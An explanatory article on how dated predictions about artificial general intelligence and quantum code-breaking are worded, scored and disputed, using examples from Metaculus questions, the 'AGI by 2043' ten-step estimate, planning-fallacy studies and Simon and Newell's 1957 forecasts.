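# Dated predictions about artificial intelligence and quantum computers, and why they rarely resolve cleanly

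## What a dated prediction is and how it is judged

A dated prediction is a claim that a stated event will happen in or by a stated year or month. Scientists and company leaders have made such predictions about artificial intelligence (AI) since the 1950s, and later began making them about quantum computers, which calculate with the quantum states of atoms, light or electrical circuits. Many of these predictions concern the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI) or Q-Day. AGI is AI that can do most or all mental work as well as people, though definitions differ. Q-Day is the day a quantum computer can first break widely used encryption, such as RSA-2048, in a practical amount of time.

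Neither event has a close precedent, and each depends on several earlier achievements. PostQuantum's *Q-Day*, a guide to forecasts of that day, lists better qubits, error correction with less overhead and more efficient algorithms among the advances needed. It reports expert answers that run from "already happened in a classified lab" to "never". If every step has to succeed, the chance that they all do is the product of each step's chance given that the earlier ones have happened. That product is usually well below the chance of any single step.

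When the predicted year arrives, the verdict depends heavily on who grades the prediction and by what rules. The futurist Ray Kurzweil has claimed that 86 percent of his predictions came true. The blogger Dan Luu graded the Wikipedia list that one of Kurzweil's admirers had cited for that figure and arrived at 7 percent. A gap that wide suggests the predictions lacked resolution criteria, which are rules fixed in advance for what evidence would make a prediction true or false. With good criteria, a prediction can reach a clean resolution, a verdict based on the original wording that informed people on both sides accept.

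### Forecasts, remarks, targets and scenarios

News reports tend to treat four kinds of dated claim as one. Only a forecast in the strict sense includes a probability, such as "a 20 percent chance that this happens before 2030". A forecaster who makes many such statements is claiming that about one in five will come true.

A remark that something is possible does not say how likely it is. In *Quantum computing*, a November 2025 post on his blog, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson called it "a live possibility" that a fault-tolerant quantum computer (one that keeps its errors under control as it runs) would run Shor's algorithm, the quantum method for breaking RSA, before the next US presidential election. When a reader asked whether he meant that encryption would be broken, Aaronson answered that factoring 15 into 3 × 5 would be enough. Another blog paraphrased him as giving the event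 "a good chance", and MEXC's *Bitcoin Quantum Threat*, a repost on a cryptocurrency site, carried the headline "Top Expert Predicts Breakthrough Before Next US Election". But "live possibility" fits a 5 percent chance about as well as a 40 percent one, so the remark will not have been wrong even if the election passes and no such machine exists.

Company targets are goals, which OTexts' *Forecasting, planning and goals*, a textbook chapter, defines as what you would like to have happen. The chapter criticizes businesses for often setting goals without forecasting whether they are realistic. Suppose a company announces a certain machine for 2029 while its engineers privately put the odds at 40 percent. The announcement may still help it recruit staff, raise money and line up suppliers. If 2029 comes without the machine, the plan has failed, but the engineers' belief may have been sound. Outsiders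 can still treat a target as evidence. In December 2025, Aaronson wrote in *More on whether useful quantum computing is “imminent”* that the year's hardware results had led him to take company "roadmaps" for 2028 and 2029 more seriously.

A scenario is a story about how the future might go. The IPCC's *Fourth Assessment Report* (2007), from the United Nations' climate science panel, describes scenarios as coherent, plausible pictures "without ascribed likelihoods", and distinguishes them from predictions and forecasts. An author can find every event in a scenario plausible but the whole sequence very unlikely, because each added detail could turn out differently. Readers can later check how closely events followed the story, but they cannot judge whether the author's probabilities were good unless the author also published some.

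### Turning a slogan into a question

The claim "useful quantum computers by 2030" fails a test that the political scientist Philip Tetlock proposed for such wording. The *Question writing and submission guidelines* of Metaculus, an online forecasting platform, include the test: could a genuine clairvoyant, given the question, look into the future and say definitively whether the thing happened? The clairvoyant would have to ask what the computer must be useful for, and whether "by 2030" means before the year starts or before it ends. A version that two strangers would judge the same way might read as follows.

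> Will a quantum computer find the two prime factors of a 2048-bit number before January 1, 2030 (UTC)? The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) must have generated the number and kept its factors secret, and the computer's operators must return the factors within 30 days. Ordinary computers may prepare the problem and process the output. A statement on NIST's website settles the question. If NIST has confirmed no such result by March 31, 2030, the answer is No. If NIST has closed, its legal successor takes its place.

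Most of these details are dull, but they prevent disputes. The absolute date removes a year of doubt about the deadline. The secret factors rule out a demonstration built around an answer the operators already knew. The last two sentences are what Metaculus calls fall-back criteria, which apply if the expected source of evidence disappears or reports nothing. Judging should also be quick. Metaculus normally rejects questions that would take its staff more than about 15 minutes to resolve.

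The rewritten question is precise, but it covers only code-breaking, whereas Aaronson puts the simulation of physics and chemistry first among the known uses of quantum computers. If a quantum computer helped to design a much better battery in 2029, the answer would still be No, and many people would find that unfair. The Metaculus guidelines suggest splitting a broad theme into several testable questions. A second question could be: "Will any chemical or drug company report spending at least $50 million on quantum computing time in its accounts for 2029?" That would capture some of the usefulness that the factoring test misses, though it would also count money that companies wasted on hype.

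Precise rules can also differ from the question people think they are answering. *Ambiguity in prediction market resolution is harmful*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, describes a market on the exchange Kalshi where the written rules did not match the headline question and traders lost money.

### Physical and logical qubits

A forecaster might prefer to define "useful" by size and predict, say, a machine with 100 logical qubits by the end of 2029. That only works if people agree on what counts as a logical qubit.

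A qubit is the quantum counterpart of a computer's bit, and a physical qubit is one hardware unit that holds it, such as a trapped atom or a small superconducting circuit. Physical qubits make frequent errors. An ordinary computer can protect a bit by copying it and taking a vote among the copies, but nobody can copy an unknown quantum state. Engineers instead spread the information of one logical qubit across many physical qubits so that they can detect and correct errors, as Google's *Tracking the Cost of Quantum Factoring* explains. Extra qubits repeatedly check whether neighbouring qubits are still correctly related, without reading the information itself, and a mismatch shows where an error probably occurred. Larger groups of physical qubits make fewer errors only if the physical error rate is below a certain threshold, according to Naru News' *What is a logical qubit*. Google built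 one logical qubit from 101 physical qubits in 2024. In October 2026 the company Quantinuum announced one made from 73, which failed about once in 200,000 rounds of checking, a record according to *A new record in quantum error correction* (Hughes, 2026). *Quantinuum Color Code on Helios* (Ivezic, 2026) reports that errors fell about 12-fold on average with each step up in the size of the code. The experiment stored information but did not calculate with it.

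Not everything that companies call a logical qubit can do this. Infleqtion, another hardware company, ran 30 "logical qubits" on 80 atoms in 2026, but Ivezic (2026), in *Infleqtion 30 Logical Qubits Rely on Error Detection*, points out that its code detects errors but does not correct them. If someone had predicted "30 logical qubits by 2027", the wording alone would not settle whether this result counted, so a prediction that counts logical qubits needs to name the definition it uses. Microsoft and the company Qolab have proposed four conditions that a scalable logical qubit should meet, and Ivezic (2026), in *Scalable Logical Qubits*, compares them with the rules of a $215 million contest run by the US Department of Energy.

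### How a verdict becomes unclear

Disputed terms are one of at least five reasons a prediction can reach its date without a clear verdict. The examples here are invented.

- Undefined terms: "Household robots will be common by 2030." One reader counts robot vacuum cleaners and another does not.
- Narrowed scope: "Our taxis will drive themselves across the country by 2027." In December 2027 the company opens a service in two suburbs and announces that it has kept its promise.
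- Contested evidence: "An AI will make a major discovery in chemistry by 2028." An AI suggests a catalyst, a human team reworks it for a year until it functions, and the two camps disagree about who discovered it.
- An achievement later overturned: "A quantum computer will beat every ordinary computer at some task by 2029." One does, in November 2029. The following February a student finds a faster method for ordinary computers.
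- An event nobody can observe: "Some government will be secretly reading RSA-encrypted mail by 2032." From outside, success and failure look the same.

Real cases are often just as petty. Rethink Priorities' *Types of specification problems in forecasting* describes a 2016 bet on whether restaurants would be selling cultured meat at a menu price below $100. Near the end of 2021, it was unclear what counted as a "restaurant" or as "regularly" selling something, so an arbiter had to decide.

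Quantum advantage is the claim that a quantum computer has done a task better than any known classical method. Evidence for it can later be contested or overturned, however good the experiment was, because someone may find a better classical algorithm. A critic argued that a classical simulation method published in October 2025 had invalidated the earlier experiments. Aaronson replied in *NISQ and quantum supremacy did not fail* that the method still needs exponential time. He thinks the experiments clearly beat existing classical computers, but he adds the condition "absent a breakthrough in classical algorithms".

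Secrecy causes the most trouble for predictions about Q-Day. *Q-Day before 2030?*, a question on the prediction market Manifold, first asks whether a quantum computer "becomes powerful enough" to crack current encryption, but then says the question resolves No if nobody has publicly demonstrated such a machine by the end of 2029. If an intelligence agency had a working machine and kept it secret, the first condition would be met, but the question would still resolve No. A judge could apply only the second condition, so the market is in effect about public demonstrations. Aaronson has warned that people may even stop publishing estimates of how large a code-breaking machine must be, if they have not already.

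Metaculus labels a question it cannot settle "Ambiguous" if what happened is unclear, for example because reports conflict, and "Annulled" if what happened is clear but the question is not. The platform introduced "Annulled" only in April 2023, so an older "Ambiguous" result may not show which problem occurred. For example, *When will it be possible to buy Quantum Computing via the Cloud?* (ChristianKleineidam, 2021) opened in January 2021, drew 25 forecasters and ended as "Ambiguous" less than two months later.

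### Median dates, calibration and the Brier score

Careful forecasts of when something will happen spread probability over many years. The median is the date by which the forecaster gives the event a 50 percent chance of happening. Metaculus' *When will a quantum computer running Shor's algorithm (or a similar one)* (2020) concerns the first factoring of one of the RSA numbers, a published list of challenge numbers. When 102 people had taken part, their combined median was January 2040. They gave a 25 percent chance to dates before May 2032 and another 25 percent to dates after November 2056, including 8.3 percent after 2100. When 136 people had taken part, the median was March 2035.

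A headline that reads "experts expect it in 2040" leaves out nearly all of this. By definition, half of the probability lay after the median, so it would not have been surprising if January 2040 passed with no RSA number factored. The spread was also lopsided, with less than eight years between the early quartile and the median but almost 17 between the median and the late quartile. In a spread with that shape, the most likely year usually comes before the median, so two reporters could name different years from the same forecast if one quoted the median and the other the most likely year.

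Judging a forecaster's probabilities requires many outcomes. Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. Suppose a forecaster makes ten predictions at 80 percent and six come true. Good calibration would have meant about eight, so she looks overconfident. But this is weak evidence, because a perfectly calibrated forecaster would get six or fewer right about 12 percent of the time. If she made 100 such predictions and 60 came true, the chance of a perfectly calibrated forecaster doing that badly would be less than one in 100,000. Both figures assume that the outcomes are independent, which is rarely true of predictions about one technology. A chip shortage, for example, could make ten AI forecasts fail together.

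The usual way to put accuracy into a single number comes from meteorology. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, wrote that the checking of weather forecasts had been controversial for more than half a century, largely because nobody could agree on a scale of goodness. The Brier score in its common form is the average squared gap between the stated probability $p_i$ and the outcome $o_i$, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not:

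$$B = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(p_i - o_i)^2$$

Zero is a perfect score, and lower is better. In the example, each of the six hits adds $(0.8-1)^2 = 0.04$ and each of the four misses adds $(0.8-0)^2 = 0.64$. The total is 2.80, which divided by ten events gives a score of 0.28. Someone with no knowledge of the events could have said 50 percent every time and done better, with a score of 0.25. Had the forecaster said 60 percent throughout, she would have scored 0.24. Squaring penalizes confident mistakes heavily, so a miss at 80 percent adds sixteen times as much as a hit.

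One missed date cannot refute a forecast of 30 percent. A forecaster who gives AGI a 30 percent chance of arriving before 2030 is saying that it probably won't. If it doesn't, the same arithmetic gives her a penalty of only 0.09. Suppose a rival said 10 percent, and an onlooker trusted the two equally beforehand. She gave the observed outcome a 70 percent chance and the rival gave it 90 percent, so the onlooker's trust in her should fall from 50 percent to about 44 percent. If she had said 95 percent, it would have fallen to about 5 percent. Repeated misses are stronger evidence against her. If she makes ten independent forecasts at 30 percent and her probabilities are right, the chance that none comes true is $0.7^{10}$, or just under 3 percent.

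## Multiplying ten steps: the estimate of AGI by 2043

A milestone chain is a series of achievements that must happen, in order or side by side, before a predicted event. Most people who name a year for AGI never write their chain down, but Ari Allyn-Feuer and Ted Sanders did in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023). They gave each of ten steps a probability and multiplied them to get a 0.4 percent chance that "transformative AGI" would arrive by 2043. Allyn-Feuer worked on AI at the drug company GSK, and Sanders was a research engineer at OpenAI. They wrote the paper for a contest held by the funder Open Philanthropy.

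In the contest, AGI meant roughly an AI that could do "nearly all" valuable work for no more than a person would cost, which the paper set at $25 an hour. An AI that outdid every living scientist but cost $1,000 an hour to run would not qualify, and neither would a cheap one that could write software but not install a kitchen. The price makes this definition easier to check than most, though a judge in 2043 might still have to decide whether AI that could do 85 percent of jobs had reached "nearly all".

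Each percentage in the table is the probability of a step given that the earlier ones have happened. The last column shows the product so far.

| Step, by 2043 | Chance | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers invent algorithms for transformative AGI | 60% | 60% |
| They find a way for AGIs to learn faster than humans | 40% | 24% |
| Running costs fall below $25 an hour per human equivalent | 16% | 3.8% |
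| Companies invent cheap, good robots and build them at scale | 60% | 2.3% |
| Production of chips and power grows massively | 46% | 1.1% |
| Human regulation does not derail progress | 70% | 0.74% |
| AI itself does not cause a derailing delay | 90% | 0.67% |
| Wars do not derail progress | 70% | 0.47% |
| Pandemics do not derail progress | 90% | 0.42% |
| Severe depressions do not derail progress | 95% | 0.40% |

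The multiplication is correct. To "derail" progress means to delay AGI beyond 2043, so the 70 percent for wars is the chance that war doesn't cause such a delay, not the chance of peace. AI itself could cause a delay if, for instance, a brilliant but expensive AGI warned people to slow down.

The authors did not expect AI to stagnate, and they gave transformative AGI a 41 percent chance by 2100. When a reader asked about the chance by 2053, Sanders guessed 3 percent.

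Multiplying ten moderate probabilities gives a tiny one. The geometric average of the steps, which is the average that matters for products, is 58 percent. It would have to be 79 percent for the product to reach 10 percent, and 93 percent for the product to reach 50 percent. Small disagreements about the steps therefore lead to large ones about the product. If every step were half as likely to fail as the authors thought, so that 60 percent became 80 and 16 became 58, the product would rise from 0.4 percent to 12 percent. The authors acknowledged this problem, writing that any such framework is "almost fated to produce low odds". They named two errors that would make theirs unfair, leaving out parallel routes to AGI and using probabilities that were not really conditional, and denied making either.

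### The arithmetic of chains

For a chain of $n$ steps that must all succeed, the rule is

$$P(A_1 \text{ and } \dots \text{ and } A_n) = P(A_1)\,P(A_2 \mid A_1)\cdots P(A_n \mid A_1,\dots,A_{n-1})$$

Five steps at 0.8 each, for example, give $0.8^5 \approx 0.33$. Multiplying is exact even if the steps are not independent, as long as each step's probability assumes that the earlier steps succeeded. Suppose two steps each have a 50 percent chance, and both depend mainly on whether investors keep paying. If the first succeeds, investors probably kept paying, and the second might then have a 90 percent chance. The chance that both succeed is then 45 percent, whereas multiplying 50 percent by 50 percent would give 25 percent.

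Some prerequisites can be developed in parallel, and the last to finish sets the date. Suppose a quantum computer needs better qubits, faster error-correction software and new control electronics, and three separate teams each have a 50 percent chance of finishing by the end of 2029. If their outcomes are independent, the chance that all three finish by then is $0.5^3$, or 12.5 percent. Each team could give 2029 as its expected date, even though the machine would probably take longer. For the machine to have an even chance of being ready by then, each team would need about a 79 percent chance of finishing. If the teams' outcomes are linked, for example because all three depend on the same funding boom, the machine's chance could be as high as 50 percent.

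People also build dates by adding up how long each step should take, and the milestone chain of the scenario *AI 2027* and IBM's sequence of quantum processors both invite readers to do so. The sum comes out too early when delays are skewed, meaning that a step can finish a few months early but may run years late. A simple model of such a step is the exponential distribution, in which the chance of finishing next month is the same however long the work has already taken. If the average duration is one year, the median is $\ln 2$ years, or a little over eight months. Five such steps in a row have medians that add up to 3.5 years. But the median of the total is about 4.7 years, and the chance of finishing all five within 3.5 years is only

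$$1 - \frac{1}{32}\sum_{k=0}^{4}\frac{(5\ln 2)^k}{k!} \approx 0.27$$

That 27 percent is still far more than the 3 percent chance that all five steps meet their own median dates, because a quick step can make up for a slow one. So a forecaster who adds medians will be too optimistic about the final date, but multiplying the chances that each step arrives on schedule will give too pessimistic an estimate.

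### Criticisms of the ten steps

Paul Christiano, who helped to develop the training of AI from human feedback, wrote the longest criticism of the 2043 estimate. His main complaint was that it treated things as separate requirements when they can substitute for one another. A better algorithm needs fewer chips, for example, and a sufficiently capable AI could manage with existing robot bodies. He compared the method to saying that the sum of five normally distributed quantities has a $1/2^5$ chance of being above average, because each quantity would have to exceed its own average, when the correct chance is 50 percent.

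Sanders replied in the Effective Altruism Forum discussion of *Transformative AGI by 2043 is less than 1% likely* that he and his co-author had multiplied conditional probabilities, and that their unconditional estimates for some steps were far lower. Christiano answered that the same objection applies to conditional probabilities. Christiano was right about the mathematics, because conditioning accounts for dependence between steps but not for the possibility that AGI arrives without one of them.

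It is harder to say how much this weakens the paper. Its estimate of running costs did consider a wide range of possible computing needs, and Christiano withdrew part of his criticism after reading that passage. He was still unsure what the 60 percent for algorithms and the 40 percent for fast learning were meant to add. Sanders explained that the 60 percent was the chance of having algorithms that could learn nearly any human task with realistic amounts of time and computing power.

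Christiano and Sanders disagreed about how quickly an AI could learn tasks in the physical world. Christiano pointed out that companies can run tens of thousands of copies of an AI at once, which should greatly shorten its training. Sanders thought this would work for Go, where a computer can simulate the game perfectly and determine who won, but less well where each mistake takes a long time or does damage. He couldn't imagine an AI becoming the world's best swimming instructor by trial and error on children. He conceded that this might be a failure of his imagination, and that an AI might first become excellent at AI research and then find a better way to learn.

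Running costs lower the product more than any other step. The paper equates the useful work of a human brain with $10^{20}$ to $10^{21}$ calculations per second, and assumes that an early AGI might need much less or much more. Christiano thought the starting figure was far too high, since AI already matched people at many visual tasks with a tiny fraction of the computing power it implied. He estimated that self-driving cars ran on about $10^{14}$ calculations per second, so on the paper's numbers it would be shocking if they worked at all. Sanders answered that the cars of 2023 coped badly with unfamiliar places, but he was willing to lower the figure somewhat. He estimated that dividing it by 10 to 100 would add 10 to 20 percentage points to the 16 percent probability for this step. The final product would still be only 0.65 to 0.9 percent.

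Christiano also objected to the five derailments. A war over Taiwan, where much of the world's advanced chip production takes place, would make AGI harder to build but not impossible, so he argued for adding up delays instead of multiplying probabilities. Sanders said the paper's figures already allowed for this, because most wars in its model did not delay AGI past the deadline. He added that a delay of a few years mattered so much because AGI, if it came by 2043 at all, would probably come near the end of the period. The last five steps therefore depend heavily on the first five. If AGI would otherwise arrive in 2032, a five-year interruption would still leave it well inside the deadline.

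Other readers doubted that the estimates for later steps fully assumed the earlier steps had succeeded. One argued that if companies had massively expanded chip production, they would probably have built many of the new factories outside Taiwan, so an invasion there would do less damage. Sanders called this a great criticism and said the estimate might rely too much on where factories are today. Another reader noticed that the risk of a depression was based on the historical record, which assumes that an economy with very cheap and capable AI would behave like earlier ones.

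The same list also contains five ways for events to slow AGI and none for events to speed it up. A commenter suggested three possible accelerators: an international race, key breakthroughs by an expensive early AGI, and an investment boom. He gave each a 5 percent chance of putting AGI back on track, so that at least one does so with a probability of $1 - 0.95^3$, about 14 percent. The authors' first five steps leave a 1 percent chance of being on track anyway, and their last five a 38 percent chance of staying there:

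$$0.99 \times 0.14 + 0.01 \times 0.38 \approx 0.14$$

The estimate thus rises more than thirtyfold. The commenter admitted that the 5 percent figures may be too generous, because a world that is off track could be off by decades. With 1 percent for each accelerator, the estimate is still about 3 percent. Sanders agreed that including such events was reasonable and said that he and Allyn-Feuer had not explicitly done so.

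That concession weakens the headline estimate more than any dispute over a single percentage, since "less than 1 percent" holds only if the three accelerators together have a chance of about 0.6 percent or less. The definition matters just as much. One reader cared mainly about whether AI could threaten humanity, which requires neither cheap labor nor good robots. Removing those two steps from the paper's calculation raises the estimate to 4 percent, and also removing the growth in chips and power raises it to 9 percent.

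Sanders suggested that the deepest disagreement was about how fast AI would improve itself, and Christiano agreed. If AI research speeds up sharply once AI does much of the work, then algorithms, running costs, robots and chip design all improve together, and the conditional probabilities in the table are too low. The table looks more reasonable if shortages of computing power or slow physical experiments hold the research back.

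### What has happened since 2023

Events up to late 2026 are most relevant to the algorithm step. AI agents now often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, AI has solved mathematical problems that had been open for decades, and it does a growing share of the leading laboratories' research. Its growing role in research supports Christiano's side of the dispute about self-improvement. For work done at a screen, this progress is also relevant to the steps on fast learning and running costs. But it doesn't settle any step by the paper's standard, which covers nearly all human work, including physical work.

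A reader who now treats the algorithm and fast-learning steps as certain, and leaves the other steps unchanged, gets an estimate of 1.7 percent. Treating the $25 price as certain too raises it to 10 percent. Most of the remaining doubt is then about robots, chips and power, and progress in mathematics is weak evidence about any of them.

No war, pandemic, depression or regulation has stopped AI development since the paper appeared, but this should change the estimate very little. If the risk is the same every year, three and a half of the 20 years without a derailment raises the chance of avoiding all five from 38 percent to about 45 percent.

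The forecast stays open until 2043. If transformative AGI arrives by then, the forecast will receive a Brier penalty of 0.99 out of a possible 1, compared with 0.49 for a forecast of 30 percent.

### Stories that look too likely, products that come out too low

AGI can seem more likely when the steps toward it are told as a story than when they are listed in a table. In 1983 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described the conjunction fallacy, in which people judge two events together to be more likely than one of them alone. This is an error because both events can't happen without that one happening. In one test, some professional forecasters judged the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations in the following year. Others judged the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that the two powers would then suspend relations.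 The second group gave the higher probability because the invasion supplied a reason for the break, which made the longer story easier to believe. Similarly, each plausible detail added to a forecast of AGI can make it more convincing while making it less likely.

In *The Multiple Stage Fallacy*, the AI risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky warned of the opposite error. His example was "Trump's Six Stages of Doom", an August 2015 article in which the statistician Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2 percent chance of winning the Republican nomination, close to the 1.6 percent that results from multiplying six even chances. Trump won the nomination. Yudkowsky thought Silver had probably failed to imagine how his view of Trump would change if Trump survived the early stages. A candidate who has just won a string of primaries is stronger than the one Silver was assessing in August.

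Yudkowsky also argues that people who list stages tend to forget the routes that bypass them, and that they avoid probabilities close to 100 percent even where those are correct. Arbital's page *Multiple stage fallacy* illustrates the second problem with the prediction markets of late March 2016, which gave Trump a 75 percent chance of the nomination. That is roughly equivalent to an 80 percent chance of collecting enough delegates and, if he did, a 90 percent chance of getting through the convention. Someone who has read about overconfidence may think 90 percent is reckless and write down 70. Over ten stages, that change lowers the final estimate from about 35 percent to about 3 percent.

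A reader accused *Transformative AGI by 2043 is less than 1% likely* of this fallacy. The authors had expected the charge and asked critics to say which routes they had missed or which figures were too low. The points about accelerators and factories outside Taiwan were fair answers. Simply alleging a fallacy is a weaker objection, because multiplying correct conditional probabilities gives the correct result however many there are. The programmer Jeff Kaufman, in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016), also thought that Yudkowsky had too few cases to show that the method usually misleads people. One of those cases was Kaufman's own estimate of whether cryonics (freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them) would work, which nobody can check yet.

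*Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* points out that listing alternative routes can also mislead. Someone who gives ten independent ways of reaching AGI early a 10 percent chance each will get a 65 percent chance that at least one works. Few people can tell a 3 percent chance from a 10 percent chance by introspection, but if the right figure for each was 3 percent, the answer should have been 26 percent.

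Allyn-Feuer and Sanders said that the product of their ten probabilities was much lower than the number they would have given by intuition, and they trusted the product. A forecaster who finds such a gap knows that one of the two numbers is wrong, but not which. Recording both numbers before the outcome is known, over many forecasts, would let someone find out which method does better.

### The planning fallacy

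Even a correctly built chain of steps gives a bad date if the estimates for individual steps are biased. Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994), in *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*, ran five studies of people's confidence that their own project will go to plan, even when they know that most similar projects have run late. Large construction projects are famous examples. Planners expected to finish the Sydney Opera House early in 1963 for $7 million, but a scaled-down version opened in 1973 for $102 million. Governments may understate such costs on purpose to get a project approved, so the psychologists studied students, who had less reason to deceive anyone.

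An interviewer telephoned 37 students who were close to finishing an honors thesis at the University of Waterloo in Canada and asked each for a best guess of when they would submit. The 33 who submitted had predicted 33.9 days on average and took 55.5. The other four had not finished two semesters later, so the average gap leaves out the worst cases. Only 30 percent of the students met their best guess. The interviewer also asked for a date assuming everything went as poorly as it possibly could. Those dates averaged 48.6 days, and just under half of the students met them.

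The guesses were still informative. Students who predicted a later date generally did finish later, with a correlation of 0.77 between predicted and actual times, so a forecaster can be good at predicting the order in which projects will finish even when the predicted dates are wrong.

Smaller tasks gave similar results. In a study of 104 students, academic work that they expected to finish in 5.8 days took 10.7, and jobs such as fixing a bicycle took 9.2 days instead of 5.0. The students had been 70 to 74 percent sure of their dates but met about 40 percent of them. Those who knew that the researchers would check their accuracy were just as optimistic as the rest. *Backward planning*, a later paper on a possible remedy, cites evidence of the bias in personal, academic and work-related tasks.

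Buehler and colleagues had 78 students think aloud while predicting when they would finish a school project. About 71 percent of their thoughts concerned plans for finishing it, 3 percent concerned possible obstacles, and 1 percent concerned past problems. In effect, the students imagined each step leading smoothly to the next.

The researchers then tried to correct the bias. They gave 123 students a computer assignment that took about an hour, with a deadline of one or two weeks, and the computer recorded when each student finished. Students without instructions predicted 5.5 days and took 6.8. Having students describe past assignments before predicting made no significant difference. Another group had to work out when they would finish if they followed their usual pattern, then write a plausible story of how that could happen. These students predicted 7.0 days and took 7.0, and 60 percent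 finished on time, compared with 29 percent of those without instructions.

But their individual guesses were no more accurate. The typical error was 1.9 days, against 1.8 without the exercise, because some students now guessed too late and balanced out those who guessed too early. Similarly, making every technology forecast later by a fixed amount could remove the average error without showing which forecasts were wrong.

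A student writing a thesis can look back on similar work. Nobody has built AGI, so there is no equally good record for it, and we can't use the size of the students' errors to estimate the size of the error for AGI. The direction of their errors may carry over better to a company that announces dates for its own products. Outsiders can err the other way. In the final study, another 123 students predicted when the students without special instructions would finish the computer assignment. Almost half of these observers mentioned the other person's past record, compared with 2 percent of the people doing the work. The observers predicted an average of 8.5 days, while the actual average was 6.8. Their predictions were off by 2.7 days on average and those of the people doing the work by 1.8, a difference small enough to be chance.

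## Simon and Newell's ten-year predictions and the record since 1957

One way to correct for a bias like the planning fallacy is to check how similar predictions turned out. For AI, the best-known early predictions date from November 14, 1957, when Herbert Simon addressed a banquet of the Operations Research Society of America in Pittsburgh. He had prepared the talk with Allen Newell, and the two later shared the Turing Award, computing's highest honor. In the published version, Simon and Newell (1958), in *Heuristic Problem Solving*, made four predictions for the next ten years:

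- A computer becomes "the world's chess champion, unless the rules bar it from competition".
- A computer will "discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem".
- A computer writes music that critics accept "as possessing considerable aesthetic value".
- Most psychological theories will be computer programs, or "qualitative statements about the characteristics of computer programs".

Simon attached no probabilities to the predictions. He based them on the speed of recent research, but warned that successful programs of the relevant kind were "still very few". Newell, Simon and their colleague J. C. Shaw had written one that found proofs of mathematical theorems. Another program played decent checkers, and several could play chess at a basic level. The mathematician Richard Bellman objected in a letter to the journal. Simon and Newell (1958) replied in *Letter to the Editor*, summing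 up his view of the predictions as "incorrect, irresponsible, and sensationalist".

### Four verdicts

The chess prediction failed by a wide margin. In 1967 the best program could beat most casual players but no master. ChessBase puts the rating of chess programs at roughly 1400 in 1970, about the level of a modest club player, and almost 4000 today. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in a six-game match that ended on May 11, 1997, as Hoekenga recounts in *Mind over Machine*. On a lenient reading, the prediction came true that day, 29 and a half years late.

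A strict reader could object that no computer has ever held the title. Sullivan (1997) pointed out in a mailing-list message, *Simon and Newell's classic AI predictions*, that no major chess organization had recognized the match as a championship. But if the rules bar computers from the championship, the prediction's own exception applies, and the prediction can never fail. In 1967, no program played nearly well enough for the exception to matter.

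Simon was both pleased and disappointed by Deep Blue's victory, according to Gobet's obituary, *Herbert A. Simon (1916–2001)*. He liked to point out that predicting ten years instead of 30 was a small error, although it had really taken almost 40. He was disappointed that Deep Blue had won mainly by brute force. His talk had been about heuristic methods, which use rules of thumb to pick out a few promising possibilities. So the event he predicted happened, but largely for a different reason from the one he gave.

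Others were just as optimistic about chess. The day after the talk, a chess column in The Spectator (1957) reported a friend's prediction that a machine would play a fair game in about two years and make "mincemeat" of the columnist in ten. Kasparov, an expert, erred in the other direction. In a 1989 interview reproduced in Chess History's *Chess and Computers*, he called the idea of a computer champion "ridiculous" and said no machine would ever beat him, but one did within eight years.

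The theorem prediction is harder to date. In the 1970s mathematicians proved the four-color theorem with a computer's help, but did much of the reasoning themselves. In 1996 a program at Argonne National Laboratory solved the Robbins problem. Sullivan thought this was the closest match, but added that the program had not discovered the theorem, since Herbert Robbins had posed the problem in the 1930s. A lenient reader can accept 1996, but one who stresses the word "important" might wait until November 2026, when Anthropic's AI Claude, guided by the mathematician Levent Alpöge, produced a computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis. A reader who stresses "discover" could reject even that, because Riemann had stated the conjecture in 1859.

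Nobody can give a year in which the music prediction came true. A computer at the University of Illinois was already composing in 1957, and Simon told his audience that "a competent judge" had found the results aesthetically interesting. The prediction was close to true on the night he made it if one approving critic is enough, but requiring a consensus means deciding which critics count and how much aesthetic value is "considerable". In 1997 Sullivan couldn't think of a good example and asked the rest of the mailing list for one.

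Whether the psychology prediction came true depends on what counts as a theory. Simon regarded programs that simulate human thought as psychological theories, which Gigerenzer and Goldstein call a bold claim for almost anyone else. By the end of his life he was disappointed that psychologists had moved on, first to connectionism, which models the mind with networks of simple units, and then to neuroscience. Connectionist models are also computer programs, so a lenient reader could include them. But the prediction was about "most theories", so checking it strictly would require a tally.

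Careless quotation can also change whether a prediction seems to have come true. The Conversable Economist blog post *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) cuts off the psychology prediction after the words "qualitative statements". In that form the prediction could hardly have failed, because psychologists have always stated most of their theories in words.

By November 1967, at least three of the four predictions had failed, and the music prediction had succeeded only on a very generous reading. Simon never accepted that he had been wrong. In *citation needed for your prediction about chess* (Rapaport and Simon, 1998), an email exchange with a philosopher, he called the predictions "a highly successful exercise in futurology" and said that he would make them again in an equivalent position. He was judging whether computers would eventually do these things, while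 his critics were judging whether they would do them within ten years, as he had predicted.

### Simon's twenty years and Minsky's three to eight

Simon also wrote that machines would be able, "within twenty years", to do "any work that a man can do". Writers usually cite a 1965 book for this prediction, but Muehlhauser (2016), in a study of early AI forecasts for Open Philanthropy, dates it to 1960. The deadline was therefore 1980 or 1985, and machines were far from being able to do this in either year.

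Muehlhauser doubts that Simon meant human-level AI. In the same passage, Simon expected people to keep a comparative advantage in some jobs, such as operating earth-moving equipment or serving customers face to face. But people can have a comparative advantage even if machines are better at everything, because it can still be more efficient to leave people the jobs where the machines' lead is smallest. Simon could consistently expect people to keep driving excavators and machines to be capable of it, so the passage supports Muehlhauser's doubt less than he suggests.

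Marvin Minsky, a leading AI researcher at MIT, may never have made an even more famous prediction attributed to him. In November 1970 the journalist Brad Darrach wrote in *Life* magazine that Minsky expected "a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being" in three to eight years. It would read Shakespeare, grease a car and play office politics. Minsky denied having said this, wrote a long rebuttal and told an interviewer in the 1990s that the quotation was "made up".

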